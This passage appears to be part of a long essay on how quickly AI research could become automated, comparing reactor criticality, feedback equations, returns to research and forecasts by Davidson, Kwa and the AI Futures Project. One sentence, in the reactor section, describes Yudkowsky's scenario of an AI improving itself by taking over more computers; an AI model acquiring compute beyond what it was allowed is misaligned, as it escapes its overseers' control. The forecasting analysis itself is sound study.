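Some jumps may instead come from random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, most models either learned the skill well or barely learned it, and the chance of success changed gradually with model size. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had improved smoothly.

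### Errors over a long project

The scoring problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If every step must be right and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success on each step | Success on a 100-step task | Task length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
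| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

A research assistant that must finish a 100-step project alone will almost certainly fail if it gets each step right 90% of the time. At 99%, it will succeed more than a third of the time, though the improvement looks modest on a test of single steps. Similarly, halving the errors in Ngo's chain of teachers and pupils doubles the chain's expected length.

A steep curve of this kind can still take years to climb. Suppose the error rate starts at 10% per step and halves every year. Success on the 100-step project would be 0.6% after one year, 8% after two, 28% after three and 53% after four. If errors halved every month instead, success would rise from 0.6% to 53% in three months. The curve of success against reliability per step is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from its shape how long the interval lasts.

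The same improvement looks much more gradual when a human supervises the assistant. Suppose a researcher divides the project into ten pieces of ten steps each and can tell when a piece has gone wrong. At 90% reliability per step, the assistant gets a piece right 35% of the time, so it needs about 29 attempts to complete all ten. At 99%, it needs about 11. The less reliable assistant might already save time if checking is quick, although it would almost never finish the project alone.

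This supports both Christiano's claim that useful assistants will come before automated research and Yudkowsky's point that the last stage can change output abruptly. A laboratory could use assistants for years, with a person checking each piece of work, and then find within a few model generations that most projects no longer need one.

Real projects don't match the formula exactly. Researchers notice and repair many of their own mistakes, and an assistant that does the same can finish much longer tasks than its raw error rate suggests. Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a complete plan and all the necessary facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Increasing model size alone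 did not fix this problem, but training models to reason before answering largely did. METR's time horizon doesn't depend on steps being equally hard or errors being independent.

### Choosing the comparison

Each side prefers the precedents that suit it. Yudkowsky complained that believers in gradual progress treat competitive manufacturing as the natural comparison and find a reason to exclude every counterexample. Christiano replied that if powerful prototypes can go straight from "does nothing" to "does something impactful", there should be precedents in ordinary uses of AI. Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold 2 might be one, but Christiano doubted it was valuable enough to count.

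The systematic counts are harder to slant because their definitions were fixed before the cases were counted. Given these counts, it is unreasonable either to rule out a jump in AI research or to treat one as the normal course of technology. AlphaGo is a reason to expect jumps more where a neglected approach suddenly receives far more resources, and the chess record is a reason to expect them less where many groups have worked towards the same measure for decades.

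None of these comparisons gives a good estimate of the interval. AI Impacts measured how far a technology moved ahead of its own past trend, not how long it took to go from slightly useful to dominant. More importantly, the ships, bridges and explosives in the survey did not do a growing share of the research behind their successors. The first nuclear reactor is a closer comparison because its output depended on a self-reinforcing process, though it didn't do research either.

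## What equations of feedback say about crossing a threshold

Yudkowsky's mathematical case for a short or invisible stage of weaker AI research assistants is an analogy to nuclear reactors. In his transcript with Christiano, he objects that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001, though the two designs are almost identical. He is right about reactors, but whether AI research would behave the same way depends on how long each round of feedback takes and how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

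### The multiplication factor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some leak out of the reactor or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more uranium atoms. A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a generation as the life of a group of neutrons from birth until they cause new fissions. The feedback strength of a chain reaction is its multiplication factor, *k*, which is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before it.

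Suppose a reactor starts with a pulse of a million neutrons. After ten generations, it has about 990,000 if *k* = 0.999 and 1,010,000 if *k* = 1.001, a difference of 2%. After 10,000 generations, it has about 45 neutrons in the first case and 22 billion in the second.

So the gap comes from repetition, and neutron generations repeat very quickly. Craig (2006), in a set of university lecture notes called *Criticality and time constants*, describes a reactor with *k* = 1.01 and a generation time of one millisecond. Its neutrons also multiply 22,000-fold, in one second.

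### The pile of 1942

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in late 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Yudkowsky says that an almost-critical pile came before the critical one by only an hour. That fairly describes the last movement of the control rod, but the approach to that point took much longer, and the team watched it on their instruments.

Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile multiplies them even below the threshold. Each spontaneous neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is ten at *k* = 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. The team measured this multiplication by leaving indium foil in the pile overnight and counting its radioactivity in the morning. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports counts per minute of 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54.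 From such readings, Fermi could calculate that the count would become infinite at about layer 56.

The effects of the weaker stage therefore grew steeply before the threshold and showed where it was, but only people with the right instrument and the right theory could see them. Yudkowsky, who tells the story at length in his 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, stresses that someone who expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56 could have killed many students. Tyrrell, a commenter, replied that Fermi had a precise model that predicted the change, whereas Yudkowsky was only warning that other people's models might fail.

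On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team pulled out the last control rod in steps. Each time, the neutron count rose and levelled off, until they pulled the rod out another twelve inches and the count kept rising. Fermi put *k* at about 1.0006 and the doubling time at about a minute, though Yudkowsky gives two minutes.

Either figure is surprisingly slow. At *k* = 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. *Nuclear Reactions*, a page on a physics website, gives a generation time of roughly 100 microseconds for this type of reactor, which would mean a doubling about every tenth of a second. But about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, after an average of some 13 seconds, when fragments of the split atoms decay. Yudkowsky calculates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that *k* was only 0.9946 without these late neutrons. The reaction could not sustain itself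 on the neutrons released immediately, so its growth depended on the late ones. Averaging the two kinds gives a generation time of 0.08 seconds and a doubling about every 90 seconds.

If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the pile's power would have doubled every tenth of a second. Raising *k* by about 0.6% would have made it grow nearly a thousand times faster. So the violent change in a reactor comes slightly above *k* = 1, where the fast part of the feedback can sustain the reaction without the slow part.

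AI research also has quick and slow returns. A better software tool can help the next day, a newly trained model takes months, and a chip factory takes years. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI improves itself by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for a factory. Suppose each gain leads to further gains of 0.9 times its size after a week, through better tools, and 0.2 times its size after six months, through a new model. The total feedback strength is 1.1, and the gains double about every eight months. If the quick part rises from 0.9 to 1.1, they double every six and a half weeks. This change is large but much smaller than the pile's, because a week and six months differ by a much smaller factor than 100 microseconds and 13 seconds.

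### From generations to years

For AI, a generation is a development cycle. The same feedback strength produces completely different calendars depending on how long the cycle lasts.

| Feedback strength | Doubling time, six-month cycle | Doubling time, one-month cycle | Doubling time, one-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | about 350 years | 58 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 7 months | 7 days |
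| 1.5 | 10 months | 7 weeks | 41 hours |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 month | 1 day |

If each cycle took six months, nobody would notice the multiplier move from 0.999 to 1.001. After five years, or ten cycles, the two cases would differ by 2%, the same as for neutrons after ten generations. A laboratory would have to complete a cycle every 53 minutes to get through 10,000 in a year.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he doesn't intend to argue by analogy from uranium to AI. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he gives a reason for caution about the comparison. Neutrons can split one atom after another in the same way, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new, and the next may be harder to find.

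### A model in which research gets harder

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this difficulty into its equations. It treats a laboratory, including its staff, computers and AI, as a single system. Capability, *x*, measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means the tasks cost about 1% less.

Four quantities determine how an improvement feeds back:

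- The recursive gain, *a*, is the percentage by which a 1% improvement would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The surviving share, χ, is the fraction of that gain that makes it through the development pipeline. It is low if AI-written work fails its tests or never reaches the next system. It can be high even where people do much of the work, so long as they check and use the AI's contributions efficiently.
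- The hardening, σ, is the percentage by which the same 1% improvement lowers productivity, because it uses up one of the easier discoveries.
- The delay, τ, is the length of the development cycle.

Progress then follows

d*x*/d*t* = *b* × *f*(*x*) × exp Φ(*x*(*t* − τ)).

Here *b* is the baseline pace of research, *f* falls as capability rises, at the rate σ, and Φ rises with the capability of one cycle ago, at the rate χ*a*. The ratio of the last two rates is Burtsev's reproduction number:

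*R* = χ*a*/σ.

For example, let *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. A 1% improvement raises research productivity by 1.5% through better AI and lowers it by 2% because the next problems are harder. *R* is 0.75, so the effect fades. If the laboratory gets better at using what its AI produces, and χ rises to 0.8, the same improvement adds 2.4% instead of 1.5%. *R* is now 1.2, so the effect grows from cycle to cycle.

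Near the threshold, a small extra gain grows at a yearly rate of roughly

λ = *v*σ(*R* − 1) / (1 + *v*σ*R*τ),

where *v* is the pace at which capability is already rising. At *R* = 1 this rate is exactly zero, and just above it the rate is tiny. With *v*σ at 1 per year and a six-month delay, an extra gain takes about a century to double at *R* = 1.01. At *R* = 1.5, it takes 2.4 years. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold without anyone, inside or outside, being able to tell from its results.

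Fast progress doesn't prove that a laboratory has crossed the threshold, either. Doubling the research staff raises *v*, which speeds up the feedback and the hardening equally and leaves *R* unchanged. The slope of a benchmark score can't separate the recursive gain from the hardening, so Burtsev argues that researchers would have to measure both over several successive cycles to find *R*.

While *R* and the delay τ stay fixed, the growth rate can't exceed ln *R*/τ, however much a laboratory spends. With *R* at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can't double in less than ten months, the same figure as in the table for reactor-style feedback. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, similarly concludes that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time around the loop rapidly approaches zero.

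This is also a problem for Christiano's schedule, in which doublings take six months, then three, and so on. The fifth doubling takes less than two weeks. If the development cycle still lasted six months, each gain would have to cause further gains many thousands of times its size within one cycle. The schedule is possible only if the cycle shrinks along with the doubling time, which could happen, for example, if most gains came to depend on quick software changes instead of training new models.

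### How an acceleration can end

Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI research has a limit, *X*, and that progress gets harder as capability, *x*, nears it. The hardening term, β/(*X* − *x*), grows without bound and eventually pushes *R* below one. Acceleration then stops, but the capability gained remains.

In his scenarios, he puts today's AI at 0, roughly human-level AI at 0.5, far-superhuman AI at 0.8 and the limit at 1. He sets β at 2 and the delay at six months, and lets the surviving share rise from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves. Only the recursive gain differs between scenarios. The columns for *R* follow from his formula.

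| Recursive gain *a* | *R* at the start | Highest *R* | Years to human-level AI | Further years to far-superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback speeds up AI progress even far below the threshold. When *a* is 0.5, *R* never exceeds 0.18, but far-superhuman AI arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. When *a* is 3, *R* exceeds one only briefly and falls back below it well before AI reaches human level. In the two fastest scenarios, *R* is above one from the first day, but human-level AI still takes 8.4 and 4.5 years to arrive.

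In the last row, AI goes from human-level to far-superhuman in about five and a half months, which is less than the six-month delay. Any help the laboratory gets during those months therefore comes from systems built before the human-level one. Weaker assistants do the decisive work, as Christiano would expect, but the final step ends before anyone has used a human-level system to build its successor.

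These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline pace so that, without feedback, human-level AI would arrive in 2050, in line with surveys of experts. He says that no direct evidence yet determines *a*, β or how quickly the surviving share rises. The positions of 0.5 and 0.8 are also illustrative. The table shows how strongly the result depends on *a*, which nobody has measured. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 15 shrinks the last interval from 53 years to less than six months.

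The limit can also move. Suppose a laboratory with *a* = 3 and nearly all of its gains surviving has reached *x* = 0.9, close to the limit of its methods. The hardening is 20 and *R* is 0.15. If someone then finds a new method that raises the limit from 1 to 2, the hardening falls to 1.8 and *R* jumps across the threshold to 1.65. The growth rate still passes through zero smoothly as a function of *R*. This is close to the kind of breakthrough that Soares expected. The equations allow for such a discovery but don't give its probability.

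Laboratories can also cross the threshold collectively. If two laboratories each have a feedback strength of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from every unit of progress at the other, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a strength of 1.1. Someone who examined each laboratory separately could therefore miss the crossing. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, three firms that learn a lot from one another go from human-level to far-superhuman AI in 2.8 years, while three secretive firms take 6.1 years, even though the open firms put in 20% less research effort.

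### Returns to research

Economists and forecasters usually express the same balance as the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency means how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. If doubling all the effort ever spent on AI software would make it four times as efficient, *r* is 2.

When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on the software's efficiency, because doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2 to the power 1/*r* times as much effort as the one before, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2 to the power (1/*r* − 1) times as long. The doublings therefore speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if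 it is below 1.

Under full automation, *r* equals Burtsev's *R*. A 1% gain in software adds 1% to research effort, so χ*a* is 1, and the hardening is 1/*r*. If only half of the gain reached research, *R* would be half of *r*.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Returns *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
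|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Progress speeds up only slightly as *r* crosses 1. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 62 months at *r* = 0.99 and 58 months at *r* = 1.01. The threshold matters in the long run, because infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time only if *r* were above 1. Over the first ten doublings, it matters much more whether *r* is 0.8 or 2 than whether it is slightly below or slightly above 1.

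The starting pace matters just as much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the same loop with computing power held fixed and treats the initial speed-up from automation as a separate parameter. If automation immediately shortened the first doubling from six months to 18 days, ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 would take less than four months. The more of the speed-up partly automated research has already delivered, the smaller that first jump would be.

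Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research, meaning that *r* could well be above one. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows that the evidence is weak. Its estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models put much of the probability above one, but together they range from below one to above it. They also depend on poor measures of both research effort and its results.

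Even a precise value of *r* from the past might not apply to automated research, because laboratories have historically added people and computing power together. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that if research needs both and one can't replace the other, a shortage of chips could hold up research however many AI researchers there are.

### Whether one is the number that matters

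Christiano and Soares discussed the threshold again in a 2022 exchange of comments. Christiano thought that Soares and Yudkowsky expected a single innovation to push feedback strength past one, after which AI would outpace human research. He didn't think one was the key number. He expected feedback strength to exceed one well before takeoff, while AI progress is still slow compared with what people can do, and progress to then accelerate over years. He would therefore forecast the speed of takeoff from the pace of AI progress, not from when feedback strength passes one.

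Soares replied that his view didn't depend much on recursive self-improvement. He cared about whichever threshold came first. His main candidate was the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, though there could also be thresholds nobody had foreseen. He thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge opaque network, and AI was not heading towards clean designs. He also guessed that he, Yudkowsky, or both had earlier confused the self-improvement threshold with these others.

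The equations support Christiano's view of the threshold itself. When each cycle takes several months, a feedback strength slightly above one changes almost nothing for years. He is also right that a laboratory could pass the threshold long before AI matches people, as happens in Burtsev's two fastest scenarios. A forecaster can therefore infer very little about how soon takeoff will come just from knowing that feedback has passed one.

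But these equations undermine the idea that people would necessarily notice a weaker stage. Fermi could anticipate the threshold because he knew what to measure and had a theory for calculating where it lay. AI researchers have no agreed measure of *R*, and the estimates of *r* don't establish which side of its threshold it is on. Christiano predicted in the same exchange that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will earn at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, and probably closer to a trillion. That would be hard to miss, but his prediction is about markets, which these equations don't include.

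We can also use the growth limit to calculate what Yudkowsky's five days would require. For the research speed-up to go from 1.1 to 10, AI's contribution has to grow ninetyfold, from 0.1 to 9 times the human one. To do that in five days, it must grow about 2.5-fold every day. With a one-day development cycle, a feedback strength of 2.5 would be enough. With a six-month cycle, the feedback strength would have to be a 72-digit number. A five-day interval is therefore possible only if AI can make most of its gains through changes that take effect within a day or so, such as new code, better use of existing models or a sudden supply of extra computers. These changes must also not run out before the ninetyfold increase is complete.

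## What models of partial automation say about the length of the interval

The feedback equations treat a laboratory as one system, so they don't show separately how long research waits for the work that people still do. Other models divide AI research into tasks and calculate how fast research proceeds when AI can do only some of them.

### How the remaining human work sets the pace

Suppose people need 100 days for a research project, and AI then makes a share *f* of the work instant. People still need 100 × (1 − *f*) days for the rest, so the project runs

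1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The speed-up is twofold when AI does half of the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Automating the first half saves 50 days but only doubles the pace. Going from 90% to 99% saves just nine days, yet it makes the project ten times as fast, because only one of the last ten days remains.

We can turn the formula into an interval by adding a rate at which AI takes over the work. Suppose that at the unaided pace of AI progress, *f* would rise by ten percentage points a year, and that the speed-up multiplies this rate. Then

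d*f*/d*t* = 0.1/(1 − *f*),

and getting from a share *f*₁ to a larger share *f*₂ takes

5 × [(1 − *f*₁)² − (1 − *f*₂)²] years.

Going from a twofold to a tenfold speed-up, as AI's share of the work rises from 50% to 90%, takes 5 × (0.25 − 0.01), or 1.2 years, compared with four years at the unaided pace. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold, as the share rises to 99%, takes 5 × (0.01 − 0.0001), or about 0.05 years (18 days), compared with 11 months.

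The early stage, in which the speed-up grows from 1.1 to 2, is the longest, at 2.9 years. A laboratory would use weaker assistants for about four years before its research ran ten times as fast, which is roughly what Christiano expects. But someone who noticed the change only when research was ten times as fast would have less than three weeks before it was a hundred times as fast, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

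The calculation assumes that AI does its share instantly, that people can spend all their time on the rest, and that nothing has to wait for experiments. It also assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next and that discoveries don't get harder. Relaxing any of these assumptions lengthens the interval.

Some AI progress may also not speed up when research does. Suppose half of all AI progress comes from new chips that arrive on a fixed schedule. Then *f* rises at 0.1 × [½ + ½/(1 − *f*)] a year. AI progress as a whole runs only 5.5 times as fast when AI does 90% of the research work, and about 50 times as fast when it does 99%.

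Alternatively, the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. On an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, AI's share of the work rises fastest at 50% and then slows, because each further step of progress removes about the same fraction of the remaining human work. If the share rises by ten percentage points a year at the midpoint, going from 90% to 99% would take six years without AI speeding up research. With the speed-up, it would take about three months.

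| Assumption | AI's share goes from 50% to 90% | AI's share goes from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points a year, all progress speeds up | 1.2 years | 18 days |
| Ten points a year, half of progress speeds up | 1.8 years | 34 days |
| S-shaped curve, all progress speeds up | 1.5 years | 87 days |

The shortest of these times are too short for a laboratory to train a new leading model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, estimate that this takes about three months, though adjusting an existing model takes much less. A laboratory that went from 90% to 99% in 18 days would therefore have to make the whole gain by adapting models it already had.

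### How hard the last tasks are

Thomas Kwa combined Amdahl's law with an S-shaped curve in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He assumed that AI was doing between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, which makes human labour 1.3 to 2 times as productive. In his median result, AI's share reaches 99% in 2032, six to seven years later, which makes human labour 100 times as productive.

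This is much longer than in the worked example, partly because labour has only a modest effect on research output in METR's model. Research also needs computing power, and Kwa assumed that output is proportional to labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, labour goes a hundred times as far, but research output is only 1.6 to 5 times as high if the number of chips stays the same. In his runs, the number of chips grows and AI's share continues to rise past 99%, so by 2035 most runs have 300 to 3,000 times the research output.

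The result is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much progress AI needs to take over more of the work. Kwa measures that progress in effective compute, the computing power behind an AI system, adjusted for better software. He assumes that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI's share of the work to rise from 50% to 73%. On the same curve, going from 90% to 99% takes between 36 and 24,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the rate he assumes for early 2026, that increase would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

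Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses" and says he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours. He would have liked to test it on earlier years, but AI did too little AI research before 2025 for the test to mean much. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His own model gives a later date only if he assumes both that automation is slow and that discoveries quickly become harder.

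He also made some choices that lengthen the interval. In his model, AI never does all of the research and can't become better than people at choosing what to try. He therefore offers the model as a forecast of when AI will be able to do researchers' work, not of how fast progress will be after that.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Tom Davidson modelled the feedback in January 2023, before AI did much research. His estimate that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them depends heavily on how much more effective compute the last jobs need. According to Astral Codex Ten, he considered gaps of one to nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and thought a gap of about four was most likely. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while. At that pace, crossing the gap would take one to nine years, not counting any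 speedup from AI's help or a rush of investment.

Davidson had little evidence for choosing the gap. People of below-average ability can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and their brains differ from those of the ablest people by less than one order of magnitude, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 was about two orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, and the improvement looked smaller than going from 20% of jobs to all of them, which suggests a larger gap.

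Davidson expected a much shorter interval once AI can do everything, with AI going from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in one to twelve months. He imagined 20,000 people who double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If discoveries become a hundred times harder in the meantime, the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. But a laboratory with enough chips to train such an AI could then run about 100 million copies of it. At that rate the doubling would take about two weeks, though Davidson's own estimate was about a month.

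The full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Alexander experimented with it and found it easy to change the date of human-level AI but harder to prevent an explosion. He could prevent one by assuming that extra researchers add almost nothing once many are working at the same time, or that the tasks AI can't do hold up all the others. The model's "conservative" settings also prevented an explosion, even after he restored both of those parameters to their usual values, and he couldn't tell which of the other parameters was responsible.

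Davidson's dates now look too late. He guessed that investors would not take AI seriously until around 2034, and his best estimate for human-level AI was 2043. With newer figures for chips and software, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

By 2025 Davidson was giving a much wider range for a related interval, the transition to AI-driven progress. He, Hadshar and MacAskill say it could take anywhere from months to decades. They define the transition by comparing the effect of adding 1% more AI workers with the effect of adding 1% more people. If 1% more people would speed up progress by 0.5%, the transition starts when 1% more AI workers would speed it up by 0.05% and ends when they would speed it up by 0.45%. They admit that these end points are arbitrary.

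The transition from partial to full automation is expected to be quickest in software, because the tasks are less varied, the work is entirely virtual and plenty of data already exists. New chip designs take many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years to build. A laboratory could therefore complete the transition in software while people still did most of the work of making chips.

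### What full automation adds when feedback is weak

When AI takes over the last human tasks, progress can jump even if it then slows down. Suppose software efficiency doubled every six months before full automation, quadrupling each year. Suppose also that the returns to research, *r*, are 0.7, so that each doubling after full automation takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. How much efficiency grows in the year after full automation then depends on how much automation speeds up progress at the start. Davidson and colleagues report estimates of this initial speed-up between twofold and twentyfold, which they call very speculative.

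| Speed-up at full automation | First doubling | Doublings in the first year | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2.9 | 8-fold |
| 10 | 18 days | 7.0 | 125-fold |
| 20 | 9 days | 9.1 | 540-fold |

With a tenfold speed-up, a laboratory makes as much progress in the first year as it used to make in three and a half years. The pace drops back to its old level after about 16 months unless the laboratory gets more chips. The acceleration is not self-sustaining, though that might matter little to people living through the first year.

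The jump depends on AI taking over the remaining work quickly. If research were already running eight times as fast before full automation, reaching ten times as fast with full automation would add only another 25%. Most of the speedup would then come earlier, while people were still doing some of the work.

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also has to estimate how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They interviewed people about ways to exceed the efficiency of the human brain and asked others to review the answers. In a comment, one author accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

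When feedback is strong, uncertainty about how far away the limit is affects the size of an explosion more than its length. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 18 days, the first ten doublings take 115 days and the next ten take only 36. If the limit were a thousand times further away than expected, or about ten more doublings, AI would need five more weeks to reach it. With *r* at 0.7, the first ten doublings take 2.7 years and the next ten take 52 years, so a more distant limit would make no practical difference for decades.

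### Coding, research taste and training

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models coding separately from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It separates them because writing code faster is not enough if people still choose the wrong experiments. Its interval starts with the automated coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The interval ends with superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

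For the period before the automated coder, the forecasters extrapolate the coding speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, estimated in August 2026 that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, a speed-up of 2. He thought that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. That amount must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. If the speed-up today were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 44 months.

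The full model shortens these doublings near the end. AI's share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of ability. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary and instead lets AI's share approach 100% without ever reaching it. Existing data can't be used to choose between these curves, because they differ only in a range that AI hasn't reached.

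After the automated coder, research taste matters most. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that he disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about how fast AI's taste improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model took one year to get from automated coder to superintelligence. Changing only the rate at which taste improves, from 3.0 to Lifland's 2.1, lengthened this to 1.75 years.

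Lifland's own forecast was much less certain. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. With his settings, better research taste alone usually wouldn't sustain an acceleration. In the median simulation, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last, though in 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter.

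The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier after evidence that coding was improving faster than expected, but the interval between stages did not shrink much. Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also came forward by about a year and a half. A commenter under the update had dates close to Lifland's but expected a longer interval, with the automated coder arriving sooner and top-expert AI later.

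In August the group changed the model to simulate the training of each new leading system, because most software improvements help only after a laboratory has trained a system with them. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. He gave a 25% probability that these steps impose a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert AI.

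The forecasters now estimate when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating three trends: time horizons, the coding speed-up and company revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had supplied the guesses behind each method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from a simple version of the speed-up method before choosing his inputs for it.

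In an example from Kwa, changing one guessed parameter in the older method, which is based on time horizons, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technology allows. If a government or a company deliberately slowed development, the interval could be longer than forecast even if every parameter were right.

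### Computing power for experiments

The main objection to a short interval is that AI researchers have to run experiments, and more researchers don't make the chips faster. In the simplest version of the bottleneck, people spend half of each project working and half waiting for results. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work, the project runs 1/[½ + ½(1 − *f*)] times as fast. That is 1.3 times as fast at 50%, 1.8 times at 90% and twice as fast at 100%, so research can't speed up tenfold however capable the AI is.

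This is too pessimistic if researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a parameter called ρ. If labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *E*, matter equally to begin with, research output is

(½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ^ marks a power. When ρ is positive, either input can substitute for the other. At zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input holds research back, and no amount of labour can lift output above a fixed ceiling.

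| ρ | Output with 100 times the labour and the same chips | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 times | no ceiling |
| 0 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| −0.15 | 6.8 times | about 100 times |
| −0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |

Davidson used −0.5 in 2023, which he took from the economic settings that seemed most similar. The AI Futures Project's median is −0.15, with a plausible range that includes zero. The ceiling is 4 at −0.5 and about 100 at −0.15. A forecast of when AI will make research ten times as fast could therefore give a date at −0.15 but conclude at −0.5 that it will never happen.

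In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. If laboratories switch readily to whichever becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Even a good estimate might not hold for millions of AI workers sharing the same chips, because it would come from years when laboratories employed hundreds or thousands of researchers.

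Kwa replies that the choice between zero and −0.15 makes little difference to the dates his model predicts. Computing power keeps growing in the model, and the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes only by a factor of 10 to 100. Each human or AI coder has about as much computing power as today in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, but much less in runs that reach it by 2030. The objection is therefore most serious for the fastest scenarios, where AI workers multiply before new chips can arrive.

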